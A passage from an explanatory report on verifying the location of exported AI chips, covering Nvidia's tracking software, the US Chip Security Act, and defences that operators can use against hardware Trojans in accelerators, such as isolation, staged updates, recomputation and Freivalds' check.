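That is often enough. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so if the chip answers a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur through fibre within 18 ms, it isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. It is much harder to confirm that a chip is in Hanoi, which is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. The answer would have to arrive within 1.3 ms, and the chip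 might need longer than that just to sign it.

With several landmark servers, the accelerator must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical version that estimates the most likely location from past measurements. This can give a smaller area, but it is easier to fool because an operator can move the apparent location by adding different delays to different answers. With the maximum-distance method, added delay only makes the circles larger.

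*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on two rented Nvidia GPUs. With 167 landmarks, the method placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site and a Blackwell B200 within 44 km. Much of the difference arose because the landmarks were denser around the B200. According to the paper, the method is meant for data centres that cooperate, and a long delay doesn't prove that a chip is outside a forbidden region, because the operator can slow the answer down. An inspector would have to visit the site to confirm that the chip is outside the region.

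A determined smuggler has several ways to cheat:

- The smuggler could extract the secret key and answer from an ordinary computer in Malaysia while the GPU runs in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could potentially do this. They propose identifying each GPU by tiny physical differences instead of a key. Their method recognised up to 100% of GPUs it had seen before, but only in small tests.
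- Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre. With a direct radio link, a GPU up to 1,500 km away could in theory answer within 10 ms.
- The simplest way is to disconnect the GPU and never answer. This reveals that something is wrong, but not where the GPU went.

Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using an accelerator, since a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it.

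### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's work on location checks became public in December 2025. TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that would estimate a chip's position from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes the result as an estimate of the country the chip is in. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a rudimentary version of the method has already worked on the H100, and wider use would need a firmware update and landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs.

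In its own announcement that month, Nvidia presented the software as a way to monitor power use, temperature and faults. It said installation would be optional for customers, and that the software could read data from the GPUs but not change how they worked. It repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

The service became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia's technical description from that time, operators can view their GPUs by "compute zones", groups of machines they have registered at the same site. The description doesn't mention a delay test. If the service relies only on this registration to locate GPUs, a smuggler could presumably register a server in Shenzhen as being in Kuala Lumpur.

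Nvidia then began requiring some customers to join the service. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to join to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to its chips. Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

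On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. During US Commerce Department audits, the providers will use it to show which chips they have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method for checking location.

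Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That shows it works as a large-scale monitoring tool, but 100,000 is less than 2% of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. The figure also isn't evidence that the service can locate a GPU whose operator is trying to deceive it.

Compulsory use could still make smuggling harder. According to Exame, US prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks, and that people involved used replica servers to fool inspectors. The accusations haven't been proven. A replica has no Nvidia key, so attestation would expose it at once. When the service was still optional, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to install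 it. If every customer has to report, a GPU that stops reporting is at least a reason to investigate.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would replace Nvidia's own policy with a legal requirement for American data-centre accelerators sold abroad. The original version from May 2025 would have required location verification within 180 days (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). In March 2026, a House committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*).

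The bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a full version in June. It gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether an accelerator has gone to a prohibited country. The mechanism could be:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all the accelerators it controls
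- a delay-based location check with a trusted landmark server
- another method that the department considers reliable

The requirement could differ between countries and customers. The department could also keep a register of each exported accelerator's location and current user, and require companies to report when a check fails. It would have to propose how the rule could work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. It could waive the rules if they seriously damaged American competitiveness and national security.

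Under the clause on kill switches, nothing in the Act directs the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). Nor does the Act direct the department to require new hardware for location checks. However, it doesn't prohibit either requirement, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched.

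The requirements could also become stricter. Within two years of the Act becoming law, the department would have to study improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, then repeat the study annually for three years. After each study, it would have up to two years to make any of the improvements compulsory. If the Act became law in December 2026, stricter rules could take effect as late as December 2033. They would apply to accelerators exported or transferred after that, so GPUs already installed in a foreign data centre would be exempt unless the owner resold them.

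The Act seems likely to pass. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott became the last negotiator to approve including it in the final bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the text had changed little, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. When she wrote, Congress had not yet published or voted on the final text. She describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June version.

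### Smuggling, surveillance and kill switches

Supporters of tracking argue that export limits do little if a buyer in one country can quietly ship accelerators to another. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Representative Bill Huizenga's office, also suggested that tracking could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for partner countries. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would recommend where it could relax controls on chips with tracking mechanisms. For Malaysia or Singapore, which have needed licences since November, relaxed controls could outweigh any harm from revealing a data centre's location. But a recommendation wouldn't guarantee them, so neither country can count on them when planning a data centre.

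Some American critics think tracking will drive customers away. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He compares them with the strict satellite export rules of 1998, after which foreign companies began selling satellites without American parts. The comparison is a fair warning for the long term, but customers who refuse tracked Nvidia GPUs have few alternatives for now, since Huawei can't even meet demand in China. The "untested" objection is also less convincing now that Nvidia itself requires monitoring software, although there is still little public evidence to support the delay test.

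One of importers' two main fears is surveillance. Fleet Intelligence collects data on a GPU's location, its power use, how busy it is and how much data it moves. Someone who saw this information for a whole cluster could probably tell when a large training run started and how long it lasted, without seeing the model or its data.

The second fear, which was also behind China's complaint about the H20, is that a tracking system will later become a kill switch. This fear has some basis. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from an American think tank, suggests that if chips gain suitable controls in future, regulators could remotely lock or slow down those in restricted locations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that works out its own location and limits what it does accordingly.

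Nvidia already signs the firmware and could disable GPUs through an update, so location reporting adds only partly to this danger. It would give the US government a current list of which accelerators are where, making it easier to target one country, and would give operators a reason to keep an outside connection open. An importer that rejects location checks but accepts every firmware update is still exposed to the larger risk, that an update could disable its GPUs.

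### Four possible compromises

**Open client code.** Nvidia has published the source code of the program that customers install for Fleet Intelligence. An importer can read what the program collects and build its own copy, so it knows it is running the published code. This addresses fears about what the program sends, but it doesn't cover the GPU's firmware or what Nvidia does with the data it receives. The importer would also have to read every new version before installing it.

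If the importer ran the landmark servers, foreign companies wouldn't need a direct connection to its data centres. But the exporter would have no reason to believe the results. The importer could program a server to subtract 10 ms from every measurement, which would make a chip appear up to 1,000 km closer to it.

Under a better arrangement, the exporter would keep its landmark server and the importer would run a gateway in front of the accelerators. The gateway would let one random number in and one signed answer out, and block everything else. If it added 1 ms to the round trip, the maximum possible distance between the server and the accelerator would grow by 100 km, which is acceptable in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hanoi. A chip built to leak data could still hide a few bytes of stolen data in its signature, enough for part of an encryption key but not for a model. Limiting each accelerator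 to one answer a day would slow this leak.

**Functions limited to location.** The exporter could promise to collect only each chip's identity and location, not its power use or activity. The exporter gives up little by doing this if it only wants to find smuggled chips. But a software update could add the other functions later, so the promise protects the importer much more if the importer can inspect and refuse updates. The United States may not accept this limit, because its November rule is about who uses rented accelerators, which their location alone doesn't show.

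**Jointly inspected security hardware.** The most ambitious proposal runs the location check on a separate processor that both sides trust, instead of on the accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around both chips. If someone tried to open the enclosure or extract the key, the accelerator could destroy itself. The paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and that producing the hardware and fitting it to existing accelerators would take another year.

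The security processor could be small and simple enough to inspect properly. At the speed of the 90 nm test in the previous section, one electron microscope could image a 5 mm² chip in about 80 hours. Some security chips, including OpenTitan, which Flashbots mentions, already have partly public designs. Both governments could watch the processor generate its key, so neither would have to worry that someone had copied it.

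But this inspection would cover only the security processor, and the GPU beside it would still be hard to check. The enclosure also creates a new problem for the importer, because hardware that destroys an accelerator when it detects tampering is a kind of kill switch. A faulty sensor or a careless repair could set it off. A version that only erased its key and reported the tampering to the exporter would be easier to accept.

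For now, the gateway looks like the most practical choice for a commercial data centre, since it needs no new chips. A sensitive cluster with no outside connection can't respond to a landmark server, so the audits in the June version of the Act would suit it better. An inspector could visit with a small computer and ask each GPU to sign a random number. The importer would check the list of serial numbers and signatures before the inspector left with it. This would expose replica servers without requiring a permanent connection. Its weakness is the time between visits, since the smugglers in the alleged $510 million case needed only a few weeks. The exporter would therefore want frequent, unannounced visits, which a military customer may find harder to accept than a daily signal.

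## Running accelerators that cannot be fully verified

No laboratory can currently verify a modern accelerator completely. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025) note in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that there is not even a standard platform for checking the security of such chips. An operator who needs the computing power can still limit the damage a hidden function could do, though which measure helps depends on the threat the operator is worried about.

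| Feared effect | Measure | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and remote commands | Isolated network | Staff carry data and updates by hand, and the maker can't help remotely | Timers, triggers in ordinary input, and secrets hidden in permitted output |
| Malicious firmware | Delayed, tested updates | A test group of about 1% of the accelerators, and known flaws that stay open longer | An update that stays dormant during the tests |
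| Corrupted results | Repeating calculations on another maker's chips | 1% more computing to repeat 1% of the work, 100% more to repeat all of it | Errors outside the sample, and suppliers who cooperate |
| Shutdown | Mixed suppliers and spares | Two sets of software, parts and engineers | A government that controls both suppliers, or spares with the same hidden timer |

### Isolation and updates

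A firewall on separate hardware can partly isolate a cluster by letting users' requests in and answers out while blocking every connection that a server initiates. The remote-management controllers need their own closed network because they can restart servers and replace firmware. In a fully sealed cluster, staff bring data in on drives or through a one-way link and check everything that leaves.

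Limiting how much an accelerator can output can prevent the theft of a whole model, but an encryption key is small enough to leak within the limit. The operator should therefore keep important keys on other machines.

Isolation doesn't stop a Trojan that needs no outside signal. In *FINN-Tro* (2026), researchers put one into a small AI accelerator on a real circuit board and triggered it with a counter. It made the model less accurate while speed stayed close to normal, and none of the checks during the design process detected it. The HAMLOCK Trojan can also activate after a set number of uses. Help Net Security points out that in a car, the resulting failure could look like wear.

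The operator can install each firmware update on 1% of its accelerators and wait a few weeks before updating the rest. With 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, this test group is worth $4 million, but it can still do unimportant work during the test. Staff should watch the group for new connections and changed results. They can also move its clocks forward to trigger any functions programmed to start on a later date.

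The rest of the cluster should then get the update in stages, because the operator may not be able to undo it. Islam and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 defends against "rollback", the loading of older firmware. This protection stops attackers from reinstalling a version with known flaws, but it could also stop the owner from removing a bad update.

Urgent security fixes are harder to handle, because waiting leaves a known flaw unpatched. Attackers can rarely reach a flaw in a sealed cluster, so its operator can wait longer than a company that takes requests from the public.

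### Repeating work on another maker's chips

A Trojan in Nvidia's GPUs probably isn't in another company's chips too, so an operator can repeat some calculations on those chips and compare the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how closely untampered chips agree. They built about 100,000 artificial models from pieces of real ones and ran them with the same random inputs on each platform. Results matched those of Nvidia's H200 for 99.8% of models on an AMD chip, 99.6% on an Intel chip and 95% on Huawei's Ascend 910B.

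The mismatches came mostly from software faults and differences in how each platform handles unusual numbers. An engineer would have to investigate each mismatch to rule out sabotage. Huawei's platform also supported 17% fewer operations than Nvidia's, so some models would need rewriting before anyone could compare their results on both platforms.

Chips from the most independent pair of suppliers are therefore the hardest to compare. The outputs of AMD's and Nvidia's chips agree well, but both companies are American and use TSMC. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2015) points out that comparing chips from two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude.

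Repeating all the work to check it doubles the computing cost. Repeating a random 1% costs much less and has a 95% chance of including at least one of 300 corrupted answers, but it would miss a single corrupted answer 99% of the time.

Chatbots need a different comparison, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then every word after it. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a test of one language model that varied only the type and number of GPUs and how many requests they handled together. The outputs diverged on 96.6% of the questions with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% with a 32-bit format.

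A better check is to give the other maker's accelerator the finished answer and see whether it calculates similar probabilities for each word. This also takes less computing time than generating a new answer, because the accelerator can process all the words at once, as it does with a prompt.

### Freivalds' check

Matrix multiplication takes up most of an AI model's computing time, and there is a way to check it without repeating it. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose an untrusted accelerator multiplies matrices A and B and returns C. A trusted processor then does the following:

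1. It stores C so that the accelerator can't change it.
2. It picks a secret vector r, a list of random 0s and 1s.
3. It calculates Br, then multiplies the result by A.
4. It calculates Cr and compares the two answers.

A(Br) always equals (AB)r, so a correct C always passes, but an incorrect C may pass or fail depending on r. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the processor detects the error. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the processor misses it.

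A wrong result passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2, as Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) explain in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*. Each further round with a new vector halves that limit. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns:

full product = 8,192³ ≈ 550 billion multiplications

one round = 3 × 8,192² ≈ 201 million multiplications

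twenty rounds ≈ 4 billion multiplications, or about 0.7% of the full product

chance that a wrong result passes ≤ (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) requires the checker to freeze the result before drawing the vector. If the accelerator had the vector in advance, it could return a wrong result that passes the check.

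Veit measured ten rounds of the check at this size, and they took 2.5% as long as the full product on an Nvidia H100 and 4.7% as long on AMD's MI300X. Counting multiplications alone gives under 0.4%. The check takes longer than that because multiplying by a few vectors leaves much of a GPU waiting for data from memory.

In that test, the same GPU did the calculation and the check, which works for finding accidental errors. But a compromised GPU could fake its own check, so an importer needs a separate processor it trusts. If that processor were 100 times slower than the accelerator (an assumed figure), twenty rounds of checking would take about 73% of the time the accelerator needed to compute the product. The processor could just keep up if it also received the matrices fast enough.

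In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) built a complete system of this kind for image classifiers. A protected area of an Intel processor sent the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU, checked the results and did the remaining steps itself. This was 6–20 times as fast as doing everything in the protected area. Using the GPU alone would have been at least 50 times as fast as the protected area, so checking still reduced the GPU's speed by at least 60%.

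*Maverick* (2026) notes that the basic method saves no computation when the accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as it does when a chatbot writes an answer for one user. Tramèr and Boneh avoid this problem by multiplying the model's fixed parameters by the secret vector once, in advance. A round for 8,192 inputs and outputs then takes about 16,000 multiplications, compared with 67 million for the calculation itself. This doesn't work for the parts of a language model that compare words in the prompt with each other, because the matrices used there change with every prompt.

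### Rounding and leaks

The one-in-a-million figure is based on exact arithmetic, but AI accelerators round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

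GPUs split long sums among many circuits and may add the parts in a different order each time, so even the same GPU can give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, as Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *TAO*. A check that required identical numbers would reject honestly computed results, so the operator has to allow a small difference, called a tolerance.

Tramèr and Boneh avoided this problem by converting the numbers to integers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) handles a step that doesn't fit this approach. It draws the random vector from a bell curve, as Ji and colleagues proposed, and sets the tolerance by measuring GPUs that run the computation as instructed.

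Veit objects to basing a tolerance on the measured errors of the product under test, because the product would then be judged against its own errors. He would calculate the tolerance mainly from the number format and the type of operation. But Yao and colleagues found that calculated worst-case limits for language models were 100–1,000 times looser than the differences they measured. Simulated attackers who stayed within the worst-case limits succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on one language model, but none succeeded against the measured limits.

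Measured limits therefore look safer, provided the operator measures chips from several makers. Otherwise, a Trojan in one maker's chips could widen the limits used to check them. Yao and colleagues tested only Nvidia GPUs, and other makers' chips may differ from each other more than those GPUs did.

Freivalds' check would catch a Trojan that swaps a model's parameters while loading them, like the one in the traffic-sign experiment, because the trusted processor checks the result with its own copy of the parameters. The check does not detect leaks, since an accelerator could return a correct product and still send both matrices to someone else.

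### Denying a Trojan its trigger

A dormant Trojan is harmless if its trigger never arrives. *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2011) presents defences based on this idea for designers who use circuits from untrusted suppliers. The defences made a prototype microcontroller less than 8% larger. Because designers build them into the chip, an importer can only imitate them from outside.

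| Trigger | Defence inside a chip | Nearest equivalent for a finished accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A count of time or operations | Cut the circuit's power before the counter reaches its target | Restart the accelerator regularly |
| One special value | Scramble the circuit's input in a way that still allows the calculation | Add random numbers to the input |
| A sequence of values | Reorder the inputs or insert dummies | Shuffle users' requests and add dummy ones |

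Suppose a buyer runs every accelerator at full load for 30 days without a fault, then restarts it every two weeks. A counter that loses its value without power would never get further than it did in the test. If each restart takes ten minutes, restarting takes up 0.05% of running time. But a counter that saves its progress in permanent memory would resume counting after each restart, and Wahby and colleagues don't consider power cycling strong enough against a hostile foundry.

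Shuffling requests is also cheap, but it can't stop a trigger that fits in one prompt. For that, the operator would have to disguise the numbers themselves. Tramèr and Boneh did this to keep users' data private. Their trusted processor adds a random vector r to the input x before sending it to the GPU. Matrix multiplication, written here as f, has the property that

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

so the processor can subtract f(r) afterwards to get the real answer. The GPU sees only random-looking inputs, which should hide a trigger as well as the data. The model's parameters remain visible.

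However, the trusted processor has to calculate f(r) in advance and can use each r only once, so it does as much multiplication as the GPU, only earlier. This could suit a hospital system that is quiet at night, but not a busy chatbot.

Some Trojans activate when an accelerator reads and writes its memory in a particular pattern. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls hiding these patterns unrealistic for AI accelerators because it would take too many extra memory accesses. An importer therefore cannot block every trigger, but regular restarts are still worth doing.

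### A chatbot, a hospital and an intelligence service

The table gives a reasonable starting point for three kinds of user. The delays and shares are judgements and would depend on the budget.

| | Public chatbot | Hospital network | Military intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst failure | Sudden shutdown | A wrong result that harms a patient | A leak that exposes agents or targets |
| Outside connections | Users' requests and answers only | None for the accelerators | None |
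| Wait before a full update | Two weeks | One month, with new medical tests | Six months, with installation by hand |
| Calculations to repeat | A random 1% | Every result that affects treatment | Every result that an operation depends on |
| Protection against shutdown | A third of capacity from another supplier | Another supplier for urgent cases, and doctors who can work without AI | Another supplier for urgent work, and five years of spares |

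The chatbot company should worry most about a shutdown because it could lose its whole service at once. Its users already expect some wrong answers, and a thief who wants their conversations can probably attack the web servers more easily than the accelerators. An ordinary chatbot doesn't need domestic chips. Government offices that want to use it for secret work should have a separate system.

Checking 1% of results isn't enough for the hospital, since one altered scan could lead to the wrong treatment. Running every scan on chips from two makers should be affordable because image models are fairly small. A doctor should look at any mismatch, and doctors also need to check results that match, because both chips will repeat a mistake in the model. The hospital shouldn't use AI where a machine would act on the result before anyone could check it, for example by setting a drug dose, unless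 a simple separate device limits the dose.

An intelligence service can't easily refuse all foreign electronics. About 98% of the microelectronic parts in defence systems are off-the-shelf products, according to a 2022 report cited by Hasan and colleagues. Foreign accelerators in a sealed room may be an acceptable risk for much of the service's work.

A system should run only on domestic hardware if a leak could get someone killed and the system can't be sealed, for instance because it must exchange data with units in the field. The need is even stronger if the chipmaker's own government is one of the service's targets. The logic dies and firmware must also be domestic, so an Ascend 910C with TSMC dies wouldn't qualify. A slow chip from an older domestic factory might be enough for a small model. If the country can't make even that, people should do the work without AI.

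### A drill for losing the supplier

A supplier can stop helping overnight, and an operator may not know how much it depends on that help until it tries to manage alone. It can find out with a drill on a small part of the cluster, lasting about a month:

1. Without warning the staff who run the cluster, block the supplier's update, licence and attestation servers and suspend its engineers' access.
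2. Set the clocks on a few servers a year ahead to find licences and certificates that would expire.
3. Wipe one server and rebuild it using only stored copies of the firmware, drivers and programming tools.
4. Remove 3% of the accelerators and have local staff replace them from the spares.
5. Announce an invented security flaw that the supplier will never fix. Staff have to block access to it or switch off the affected function.
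6. Switch off all of the supplier's accelerators in the test area and move the most important work to the other maker's chips.

Each operator should set targets beforehand. The chatbot company might aim to restore a third of its normal service within a day, and the hospital to have doctors reading urgent scans without AI within an hour. The intelligence service might aim to run for a year without outside help, which a one-month drill can only partly test.

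Step 6 is the most likely to fail, because software that nobody has tried on the other maker's chips probably won't work the first time. A hostile update could stop all the installed accelerators at once, whereas an ordinary embargo leaves them running and gives the operator months to adapt. The operator should repeat step 6 after every major software change, even if it runs the full drill only once a year.
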